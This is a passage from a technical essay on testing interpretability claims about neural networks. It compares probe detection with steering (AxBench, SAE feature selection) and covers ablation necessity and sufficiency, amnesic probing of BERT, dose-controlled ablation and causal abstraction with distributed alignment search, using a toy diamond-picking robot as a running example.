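A readout can identify a concept perfectly and still be a poor guide to the model's output. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma-2-2B about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated invented from real entities with an AUROC of 1.000, but the model still made up an answer about 70% of the time on a set of 100 such questions.

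### The agreement condition

A stricter test is to predict an intervention's effect before running it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this precise with a condition they call agreement. Let ℓ_y be the model's logit for an output word y, which is the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Δℓ_y is the change in this logit that a researcher observes after an intervention, such as removing a concept. Δ̂ℓ_y is the change that the account predicts without running the altered model. Agreement requires that

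|Δℓ_y − Δ̂ℓ_y| ≤ ξ

for every intervention in a specified family, where ξ is a tolerance chosen by the researcher.

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B to make such predictions possible. They annotated its training data with more than 33,000 concepts and routed its computation through a layer that splits each logit into a sum:

ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

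Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is the residual that no concept accounts for. Suppose "sports" contributes 1.5 to the logit for the word "goal", "politics" contributes 0.3, and the residual is 2. The account then predicts that removing "sports" will lower the logit by 1.5. Since the contributions add up, the prediction is exact and ξ can be zero. This guarantee is for the logit of one word and is much weaker for a whole paragraph, because each new word changes the input for the next.

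Predictions can match the model's behavior exactly even when a concept is mislabelled. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The predicted effect of changing the variable is correct, but the label leaves out part of what the variable encodes. When the residual is large, an explanation can also give each concept's contribution exactly and still account for very little of the output. Madsen and colleagues therefore add conditions for the accuracy of the labels and for the share of the output that the concepts account for. Another condition limits interventions to kinds that occurred in training, so that the observed change isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar input.

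Some researchers argue that probes and SAEs trained on an ordinary model fail the agreement condition, because nothing in the model's training ties the directions they find to its output. A safer claim is that agreement isn't guaranteed. Anyone with access to the activations can write down a predicted change, run the intervention and compare the result with the prediction.

This is easy to do for the diamond robot if we treat the sum d + 2w as its output. An account on which the robot acts on g with a weight of 1 predicts that setting g to 0 on a diamond will lower the sum by 1. In fact the sum stays the same, so the gap is 1. An account that uses d instead of g predicts the effect of setting d to 0 exactly, but if it omits w, it is wrong by 2 when we set w to 1. An account can therefore satisfy the condition for one family of interventions and fail it for another.

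The account based on g would pass with a tolerance of ξ = 1. An account that always predicts "no change" will pass whenever the real effects are smaller than ξ, so the value of ξ means little unless researchers also report how large the observed effects were.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison between detecting a concept and controlling it. The study took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of SAE directions and tested about a dozen methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and 72 ordinary answers from the Gemma models served as counterexamples. The evaluation texts included difficult cases that used a related word in a different sense.

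For detection, each method had to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The table gives averages over both models and all four layers.

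| Method | How it works | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompt | Asks a language model to rate the text; steers with a written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
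| SAE-A | The SAE entry that best detects the concept in the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | Counts the words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE | The SAE entry whose description supplied the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

DiffMean and the probe detected concepts almost equally well, but DiffMean's steering score was more than twice the probe's. The two SAE methods give a cleaner comparison because they use the same dictionary and differ only in which entry they use. Choosing the entry that best detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

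A classifier that counts words and doesn't use the model's activations scored 0.914 on detection, so a high detection score on this benchmark is weak evidence of what the model encodes. Wu and colleagues attribute the classifier's score to statistical biases in text generated by language models. One possible source is that GPT-4o-mini generated the positive examples while the Gemma models generated the ordinary negative ones, so a detector could partly be distinguishing GPT-4o-mini's text from Gemma's.

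Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argued in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the SAEs did badly because Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong entries. They distinguish input features, which register something in the text, from output features, which influence what the model writes next. To tell them apart, they apply the model's final output step directly to each feature's direction and list the 20 words that the direction most favours. For the input score, they take the words that activate the direction most strongly and calculate what share of them are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the direction raises the probability of a word on the list after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

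In a study by Arad and colleagues, one feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 because it responded to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated the word "school". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Few features scored high on both measures. Features with high input scores were concentrated in early layers, and those with high output scores in late ones.

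When Arad and colleagues kept only entries with an output score of at least 0.1, the SAE's steering scores on the two layers of Gemma-2-9B were 0.546 and 0.470, up from the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 when they repeated the experiment without the filter, so the filter explains only part of the improvement. The filter also removes some concepts from the SAE's average, whereas the scores for competing methods cover all of them. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

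The output score is a small steering experiment, so its success shows that one intervention can help predict another, but not that passive observation would be enough. The same is true of *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), which also improved steering by choosing entries according to their effect on the model's confidence in its next word. The output-score filter also doesn't work equally well everywhere. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model choose entries based on descriptions of what activates them and how they affect the output. Its measure accounts for how many concepts remain after the selection. On Gemma-2-2B, this method did 30.5% better than the output-score filter and 23.2% better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same quantity, the output-score filter did slightly worse than no filter.

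Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE entries using posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They gave an entry a tag if it was active in a large share of the words of posts with that tag and rarely in other posts. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with their 50 best matches from each site, the scores for several sites were close to that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, though still below that of prompting. Removing the output-score filter from their procedure made little difference, which surprised them because they had then selected the entries purely by how well they predicted the tags.

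The two experiments select entries differently, so this result does not necessarily contradict the SAE-A result. AxBench starts with a concept and takes the best available entry, even if none suits it. Jørgensen and Hansen search all combinations of entries and tags and keep only the best. Very good detection by a single SAE entry may therefore be a useful sign that steering will work, but good detection of an arbitrary concept is not. The later work has moved SAEs up the steering ranking without overturning the main finding of Wu and colleagues.

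### Decodable but not controllable

The experiments on invented entities help explain why a direction that detects a behaviour does not always control it. Galeone and colleagues first studied a case in which one direction did both. When asked for data in the JSON format, the model always wrapped it in unwanted formatting marks. The researchers took the direction in activation space that favours an opening brace over those marks. Projecting the activation onto this direction showed whether the model was about to add the marks, and adding the direction to the activation removed them every time. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

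Subtracting the average activation on real entities from the average on invented ones gave a detection direction that separated the two perfectly. But steering with it made the model refuse less often and fabricate more. Amplifying an SAE entry that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones did not change the refusals, even at 50 times its normal strength. Steering with a direction built from cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" reduced fabrication from about 70% to 40%.

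They then compared this last direction with one built from words that open a refusal. The cosine between them was 0.12, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The two lists of words overlap, which may explain part of even this weak alignment. The two detection directions were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11, although both separated invented from real entities almost perfectly. Many different directions can detect the same thing, just as d, g and u do in the robot, and most of them need not affect the output. Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards refusal made the model refuse 60% of questions about plausible-sounding inventions, up from 13%.

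Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine doesn't predict which concepts someone can steer. Measured in the same way, it was close to chance for behaviours they could steer as well as for those they couldn't.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) documents a similar gap for medical errors. It also cites a study of tool-using models in which a probe reached an AUROC of 99% but the model still failed to act. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, found that models' activations group Yami, a language of Taiwan, with related languages and others that have little training data. But intervening on language-specific neurons worked no better than intervening on random ones. In such cases the model may not use the information, or the researchers may have intervened in the wrong place or with the wrong method. *Representation Without Control*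 (2026) stresses the first possibility, that a readable state may have no causal connection to the output.

Steering can also work where a readout fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Its readout applied the model's final output step to intermediate activations and checked whether the right answer was among the ten highest-ranked words. Across 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked without the readout in 10 cases, and the readout worked without steering in only 3. In one model, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the readout found it in 5.6% of cases. A trained probe might have found more, so "not decodable" here means only that this readout failed. Still, a researcher using only this readout would have missed directions that control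 the model's behaviour.

### Is prediction enough?

Someone might argue that understanding a network just means being able to predict it. On this view, if an account predicts everything the network does, whether a state really represents diamonds makes no observable difference. As long as predictions based on g hold, g is as good an encoding of diamonds as d.

The usual reply is that predictions based on a correlate fail when the correlate and the concept no longer occur together. If d tracks diamonds and g tracks glitter, anyone who relies on g will wrongly predict that the model will pick up a piece of glittering glass. More data in which diamonds and glitter occur together would not have prevented this error.

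A defender of the view can answer that this is a failed prediction, and that the remedy is to require more varied predictions. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, includes this requirement in its definitions. A property is weakly decodable if a probe works on new examples of the same kind as its training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe also works when the input is deliberately changed. For example, replacing an instruction about a red mug with one about a blue bowl tests whether the probe's output depends on the instruction or only on red mugs. Even strong decodability does not establish that the model uses the signal, so a further test by steering is needed.

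The defender is right that g's flaw would show up as a wrong prediction, either about glass or about what happens when someone sets g to 0. But the defender has then given up the original claim that predicting outputs on the available data is enough. Correct predictions of behaviour also don't show that the encoding is labelled correctly. Suppose that d tracks glitter. Someone who can read d will still correctly predict that the robot picks up the glass, because d equals 1 and the robot acts on d. The label "diamond" is wrong, but the error shows up only when someone uses the label to predict the value of d. The step from object to encoding therefore needs a separate test from the step from encoding to behaviour.

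A predictor can succeed without providing understanding. An exact copy of a network predicts all its outputs and the effects of all interventions without error, and anyone who downloads an open model has such a copy. Madsen and colleagues exclude this kind of success by requiring that the change be predicted from the concepts' contributions alone, without running the altered network.

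## Changing the concept and watching behaviour

An edit can separate d from g in the diamond robot because the robot uses d and ignores g. No measure of how well a readout predicts the output could separate them in the robot's data. Removing an encoding tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and setting it tests whether it is sufficient.

### Necessity and sufficiency as quantities

Let B(s) measure, for an input s, the behaviour that depends on the concept. It might be the probability that a model gives a certain answer. Then

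necessity = average of [B(s) − B(s with the encoding removed)] over inputs that contain the concept

sufficiency = average of [B(s with the encoding set) − B(s)] over inputs that lack the concept

For the robot, B is 1 if it picks up the object and 0 if it doesn't. Removing d from a diamond lowers d + 2w from 1 to 0, so the robot leaves every diamond and the necessity of d is 1. Setting d to 1 on a stone raises the sum from 0 to 1, so the robot picks up every stone and the sufficiency of d is also 1. The necessity and sufficiency of g are both 0, because the pick-up rule doesn't contain g. The steering scores in AxBench measure something close to sufficiency, although more fluent outputs also score higher.

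Both quantities depend on the inputs. Averaged over all objects instead of only diamonds, the necessity of d is 0.1, since the robot would not have picked up nine in ten of the objects anyway. Both also depend on the size of the edit. Lowering d from 1 to 0.6 does not change the robot's behaviour, but lowering it to 0.4 stops the robot from picking up diamonds. A graded measure, such as the sum d + 2w, would change with both edits.

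The replacement value matters just as much. The table shows how necessary d is on diamonds when its value is replaced with zero, with each of two means, or with values from other inputs (resampling).

| Replacement for d | Value | Measured necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| Mean over the original data | 0.1 | 1 |
| Mean over a sample in which six objects in ten are diamonds | 0.6 | 0 |
| Value for an object drawn at random from the original data | 0 or 1 | 0.9 |

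A researcher who collected too many diamonds and used the mean would conclude that the robot doesn't need d. Resampling gives 0.9 because one replacement in ten comes from another diamond. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that an ablation supports a claim only about the edit and prompts tested.

### Ablate, modify and correct

In a real network, unlike in the robot, we can't see which numbers to edit because we don't know in what form the later layers use a concept. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. A probe qualifies if it detects the property and the downstream part of the network could plausibly decode the information in the same way. If the downstream part is linear, for example, the probe must be linear too. An edit has to work on all qualifying probes, because any one of them may decode the property differently from the network.

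An ablate intervention on a property Z is an edit that turns the activation h into a(h) and meets two conditions. It must make every qualifying probe g for Z less certain:

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is the entropy of the probabilities that the probe assigns to the possible labels. It must also leave the activation otherwise unchanged. For every other property Y, the predictions of every qualifying probe g_Y must stay about the same:

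D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If an edit meets both conditions and makes the system's output worse, the system was using the information about Z on that input.

Harding illustrates the second condition with the sentence "The man with the children [MASK] at us", where BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose a researcher suspects that BERT relies on whether each noun is singular or plural, removes that information from an activation, and finds that BERT no longer favours either verb form. This result isn't enough to confirm the suspicion, because the same activation also encodes the sentence's grammatical structure. If the edit scrambled that too, BERT may have stopped favouring "waves" because it could no longer identify which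 noun was the subject.

A modify intervention moves the probes towards a chosen answer instead of towards uncertainty. If q is the chosen distribution over labels, every qualifying probe must end up closer to it than before:

D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h))

Everything else must again stay unchanged. A correct intervention is a modify intervention in which q is the true answer. If it improves the output, the activation had misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly rejects a sentence about waltzes. The researcher changes the activation for "waltzes" so that the probes shift towards "noun", then checks whether BERT gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. In practice, researchers approximate this by changing the activation h in small steps that reduce a probe's error L, h → h − α∇L, where α sets the step size. They usually use one probe rather than all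 the qualifying ones.

The robot example shows that these definitions are stricter than common practice. Setting d to 0 on a diamond does not count as an ablate intervention, because a probe that reads d assigns probability 1 to "diamond" before the edit and 0 after it, so its entropy is zero both times. The edit is closer to a modify intervention towards a false answer, but it doesn't leave everything else unchanged, as the definition requires. In the robot's data, a probe that reads d also detects glitter perfectly, so changing d changes the answer about glitter too. Harding accepts that when two properties are correlated in the data and no edit can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activation represents.

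Nobody can train a probe for every other property, so Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, choosing the smallest edit that has the intended effect, and comparing its side effects with those of random edits of the same size. The result is a matter of degree, which Harding considers an advantage.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues made this kind of test popular with *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed six linguistic properties from the activations that BERT passes to its word-prediction layer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier to predict a property, deletes the directions that the classifier relies on, and repeats this with new classifiers until one does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.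 As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

In the main version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time. Removing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced its accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it to 90%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not reduce its accuracy, although a probe could detect that information with 85% accuracy. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was about 0.09.

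The largest drop in accuracy was the least informative result. Removing each word's syntactic role, such as subject or object, reduced accuracy to 7%, but this meant deleting 738 directions from BERT activations that have only 768 dimensions. Deleting 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12%. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its training, both deletions gave the same accuracy, 4.67%.

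Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three of the properties with more selective methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the average activation for that label minus the average for all the others. LEACE also uses the labels to find what to delete, and it provably stops any linear classifier from recovering the property afterwards. Each cell gives word prediction accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

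| Method | Syntactic role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the drop is not evidence that BERT needs those two. The selective methods removed at most 45 directions, and deleting that many random directions did almost nothing. Syntactic role therefore matters to BERT, but much less than the original figure suggests. Its measured necessity is 85 percentage points with INLP, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, for the same model and behaviour.

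As another control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied the correct labels for the removed property alongside the edited activations, as Elazar and colleagues had done. If accuracy dropped because the property was missing, the labels should restore it. For syntactic role, accuracy returned to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP, which had evidently destroyed other information too. The effects on individual word types also suggest this. INLP made BERT about 10 percentage points worse at predicting verbs, while the other two methods did not affect verbs and mainly hurt predictions of function words such as "the".

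None of these methods guarantees complete removal. The proof for LEACE covers only linear classifiers, and Harding notes that non-linear probes can still detect a property after INLP. If the rest of the network can also read the property non-linearly, the measured necessity will be too low.

### Concepts shared by an answer and its reasoning

A more recent test concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. This reasoning may have little to do with how the model arrives at its answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer questions from four datasets twice, once directly and once after writing out their reasoning. They kept the questions on which both answers agreed. For each run, they used an SAE to convert the activation at the answer position into features, then listed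 the features active in both runs. To measure how necessary these shared features were, they subtracted the features' contribution from the activation in the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

The drop varied by model and task. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it averaged 0.92 across layers on easy science questions but only 0.17 on school mathematics. As a control, the researchers removed features that were active only in the direct run, keeping the total size of the edit the same. This control is essential because removing a large part of any activation will probably disturb the answer. It lowered the probability by 0.14 on the science questions and 0.07 on mathematics. On the same science questions, the gap between the two edits was smaller for Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the shared features lowered the probability by 0.37 and the matched control lowered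 it by 0.17, so nearly half of the effect was unrelated to whether the features were shared.

The edit removed an average of 10 to 61 features at once, depending on the model and dataset, so it tests whether the whole set is necessary, not whether the model needs any particular concept. Some of the features were active on almost every question, so they are more likely to encode the format than the content. When the researchers kept the features active on more than 90% of the questions, the effect didn't change in the two Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 30% of the effect remained on a set of logic questions.

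Wang and colleagues also report a test of sufficiency, on the three multiple-choice datasets. They replaced the activation with zeros, restored only the shared features, and calculated

recovery = (p_restored − p_zero) / (p_original − p_zero)

where each p is the probability of the original answer. Recovery averaged 1.05 for the shared features and 0.45 for equally many random features from the direct run. But this is a different kind of sufficiency from the one defined above. It shows that the shared features can preserve an answer the model was already going to give, not that they can produce it on a question where they were absent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the random features recovered at least 92% of the answer's probability, so the test hardly distinguishes shared features from others in that model.

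### Backup copies

A network may encode the same concept more than once. For example, the robot could have another entry, d₂, that always equals d, and pick up an object when d + d₂ + 2w exceeds 0.5. The sum for a diamond is then 2. If a researcher removes either d or d₂, the sum falls to 1 and the robot still picks up the diamond. Each entry has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, but removing both stops the robot from picking up the diamond.

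A graded measure would expose this backup, because removing d lowers the sum from 2 to 1. But if the robot used the larger of d and d₂ instead of adding them, even a graded measure would show no change. The network can therefore use an encoding that fails the test of necessity. A researcher who finds one effective direction also can't assume that it is the only one. For example, researchers first reported refusal, the tendency of a chat model to decline harmful requests, as a single direction and later as several.

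Language models also seem to compensate for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a language model with 7 billion parameters complete factual statements, such as which sport a given athlete plays. They measured how much each layer's output directly contributed to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although one would expect it to be larger because ablation also deprives later layers of information. In two examples, a later attention layer contributed much more to the answer after they ablated an earlier one, apparently making up for its loss, although the compensation in the model was only partial.

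Some later layers had been opposing the top answer, and they opposed it less after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation works this way in general. On their account, certain components, which they call counterweights, always oppose the signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal therefore also removes the opposition, and no component starts compensating after the damage.

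### Measuring the dose

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had to control how much of the signal they removed. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each statement with another that differed in a single fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Suppose such a neuron has the activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. With m as the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a, replacing the activation with any value v amounts to a dose of

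λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The dose is 1 if v is the original value, 0 if v lies halfway between the values on the two statements, and −1 if v is the partner's value. Suppose the neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2 and Δ = −2. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which inverts the signal at twice its normal strength when the researcher meant to remove it. Replacing the value with the mean of a balanced dataset gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair, and pairs that differ little receive large doses. With resampling, the dose depends on which other input supplies the value. This may be one reason the effect of resampling varied so much between replacement prompts that McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 of them.

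Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict at different doses. A component that switches on only after damage would contribute the same amount until the signal became weak, and then more. A counterweight should follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

E is the component's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight. For 68 of the 81 components, γ was reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and used them to predict the contributions at doses of 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is stronger evidence against a sudden switch than for an exact line, because many smooth curves would fit about as well. The evidence also comes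 from one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers had picked components whose weights favoured or suppressed words related to truth. In a separate check on GPT-2 small, seven of ten attention heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

Counterweights and backup copies affect tests of necessity differently. Suppose an encoding adds 5 to the score of an answer, and a counterweight responds by subtracting 2. Removing the encoding removes both effects, so the score falls by 3. That drop correctly measures how much the behaviour depends on the encoding, even though the encoding's direct contribution is 5. With a backup copy, the score may not fall at all, even though the network was using the encoding.

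The dose also shows when an edit has pushed an activation outside its normal range. Harding worries that such an edit can make the network behave strangely, and that each later layer may compound the effect. A change in behaviour may then show only how the network reacts to abnormal activations. Ahmad and colleagues therefore claim a linear response only for doses between −1 and 1, where the neuron's value stays between the two it takes naturally. Beyond −1, the response of the later components levelled off.

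An activation can be abnormal even when each of its numbers has a normal value. When a researcher sets d to 1 on a stone, every entry has a value that it also takes in the data, but no object in the data combines d = 1 with g = 0 and u = 0. Resampling one component at a time has the same weakness. The robot ignores g and u, so the odd combination does no harm, but a real network might respond to it. An edit can even change behaviour through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as setting w to 1 would.

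### Removal that can be checked

Backup copies are hard to rule out because training determines where a network stores a concept, and researchers have to search for it afterwards. In *sparse concept anchoring*, a method from 2026, researchers instead choose a place for the concept before training and push the network to use it, according to its developers' summary, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*.

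Researchers tried this with the concept "red" on a small network that compresses a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. During training, an extra term in the objective pulled examples labelled "red" towards a fixed direction. About 83 such examples among 96,064 were enough, even with deliberately unreliable labels. After training, the researchers deleted the part of each activation that pointed towards red.

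Knowing where a concept is encoded makes it possible to calculate what should happen when it is removed. Without information about redness, the network should turn pure red into medium grey. Each of the three colour channels is then wrong by half its range, so the mean squared error should be 0.25. The researchers measured 0.28. As predicted, the damage to other colours grew with the square of their similarity to red, so orange was somewhat affected and lime was not.

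This deletion is reversible, because anyone with the weights can leave it out. When the researchers tried to remove red permanently by setting the weights of its dimension to zero, they damaged cyan as well. Training had placed red on the intended dimension but had not kept other colours off it. They then trained a version in which a further term pushed all colours away from that dimension early on, before red settled there. Setting the weights to zero now raised the error for red to 0.34, close to the predicted value of one third, with no measurable effect on cyan.

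An error close to the predicted value is better evidence of complete removal than a failed probe, because a hidden copy of red would have let the network achieve a lower error. But a colour is a much simpler concept than honesty, and all information in this network must pass through a single bottleneck. In a language model, information about a concept could bypass the edited layer, or return through attention to earlier words that mention it. The developers have not yet tested the method on a language model.

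## Matching the network to a causal model, and interventions that mislead

Tests of necessity and sufficiency check whether an edit changes a behaviour. Causal abstraction is stricter, because the behaviour must change as an explicit causal model predicts. A researcher writes a small causal model of how the network might solve a task, with the concept as one of its variables, and specifies which part of the network corresponds to that variable. The hypothesis passes if interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the causal model.

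### Interchange interventions

A post by the Stanford AI Lab explains the method using a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the subtotal in one hidden neuron, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), the subtotal would be 4 and the answer 9. On (4, 5, 6), the subtotal would be 9 and the answer 15. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the first subtotal with the second should change the answer for (1, 3, 5) to 9 + 5 = 14. To test this, the researcher records the neuron's value on (4, 5, 6) and inserts it while the network processes (1, 3, 5). An output of 14 supports the hypothesis, and is fairly specific evidence because neither input adds up to 14.

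This swap is an interchange intervention. The input the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's output after the same swap. A network can perform the task perfectly and still have a low IIA, because it may reach the right answers by another method, such as adding the last two numbers first.

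Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general requirement as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the small causal model, i is an intervention on the network, and Run gives the values of all variables at the end of the computation. The function τ translates the network's values into values of the small model, and ω translates interventions in the same way. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the small model. In practice, researchers test a sample of swaps, using only values that the network takes on real inputs.

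For the diamond robot, the simplest causal model has one variable D, which is 1 for diamonds and 0 for everything else, and the robot picks up an object if D is 1. Swapping the entry d between objects gives an IIA of 100%. Swapping g doesn't change what the robot does with the base object, but this still agrees with the causal model whenever the base and the source are both diamonds or both non-diamonds. If both come at random from the original data, this happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so g has an IIA of 82% even though the robot ignores it. If half the objects are diamonds, its IIA falls to 50%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the IIA of a swap that has no effect.

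### Distributed alignment search

The robot stores d in a single entry, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons. A group led by Atticus Geiger therefore developed distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for the variable in a new set of coordinates. The alignment map φ converts activations into these coordinates. It must be invertible, so that the researcher can convert the edited coordinates back into an activation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe a procedure that comes down to these steps:

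1. Choose a causal model, one of its variables V, a layer of the network, and the number k of coordinates that will stand for V.
2. Start with an untrained alignment map φ. In the original method, φ is a rotation, so each new coordinate measures the activation along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
3. Draw a base and a source, run the network on both, and convert their activations h_b and h_s into φ(h_b) and φ(h_s).
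4. Replace the k chosen coordinates of φ(h_b) with those of φ(h_s), convert the result back with φ⁻¹, and run the remaining layers.
5. Run the causal model on the base with V set to its value on the source. Its output y is the target.
6. Adjust φ by gradient descent to reduce −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the network gives to the target after the swap. Leave the network's own weights unchanged.
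7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for many pairs, then measure the IIA on pairs that played no part in training.

With a rotation and a single coordinate, the swap in step 4 simplifies to

h_b + ⟨v, h_s − h_b⟩ v

where v is the learned direction, with length one, and ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The swap measures how far the two activations differ along v and moves the base by that amount.

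Geiger's group tried DAS on the hierarchical equality task, in which the network sees two pairs of objects and must decide whether both pairs match or both pairs differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. The group reports that it could not find sets of neurons that played the role of these intermediate results, but that rotating the activations was enough to reveal the results.

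DAS chooses the direction that makes the network's output best match the causal model's after a swap. It does not test whether the network uses that direction when nobody intervenes.

### A perfect score from an unused direction

The diamond robot shows what can go wrong. The direction v = (u + w)/√2 points equally along u and w. The robot's rule gives u no weight, and w is zero for every object in the data, so neither entry normally affects which objects the robot picks up.

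Swapping a diamond's value along v into a stone raises both u and w from 0 to 0.5, because the two activations differ by 1/√2 along v. The sum d + 2w becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and the robot picks up the stone. In the opposite swap, a diamond's u falls from 1 to 0.5 and its w from 0 to −0.5, so the sum becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the robot leaves the diamond. Swaps between two objects of the same kind change nothing. The IIA of v is therefore 100%, the same as that of d.

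The swap works because u distinguishes diamonds from stones and w can change the robot's behaviour. Patching along v transfers the difference in u to w, although the robot itself has no connection from u to w.

Ablating v would not reveal the mistake. Removing a diamond's component along v also leaves u at 0.5 and w at −0.5, so the robot ignores the diamond. This makes v look necessary as well as sufficient. To reveal the mistake, the researcher would have to set both u and w to zero. The robot would then still pick up the diamond, because d is still 1.

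Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda described this effect in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* and called it an interpretability illusion. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) summarise the illusion in *Parasite Features* as combining a direction that separates the inputs but doesn't affect the output with a dormant direction that affects the output but doesn't separate the inputs. Makelov and colleagues considered such interventions unfaithful because they rely on the network's null space, the directions along which a change doesn't affect the output. In the robot, u is in the null space.

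Zhengxuan Wu and others, again including Geiger, replied that a faithful representation can also lie partly in the null space. Suppose an earlier layer of the robot raises d and u together whenever it recognises a diamond. The natural direction for "diamond" at that layer is (d + u)/√2, even though the pick-up rule ignores u. Giving a stone a diamond's value along this direction sets both d and u to 1, and the robot picks up the stone because d is 1, as it would a diamond.

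The reply refutes a general rule against every use of the null space, but it doesn't justify using (u + w)/√2. Leaving u out of both swaps shows the difference. Swapping d alone still makes the robot pick up the stone, while swapping w alone does nothing, because w is zero for both diamonds and stones. (u + w)/√2 is misleading because its information comes from one entry, u, and its effect comes from another, w.

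### Parasite features

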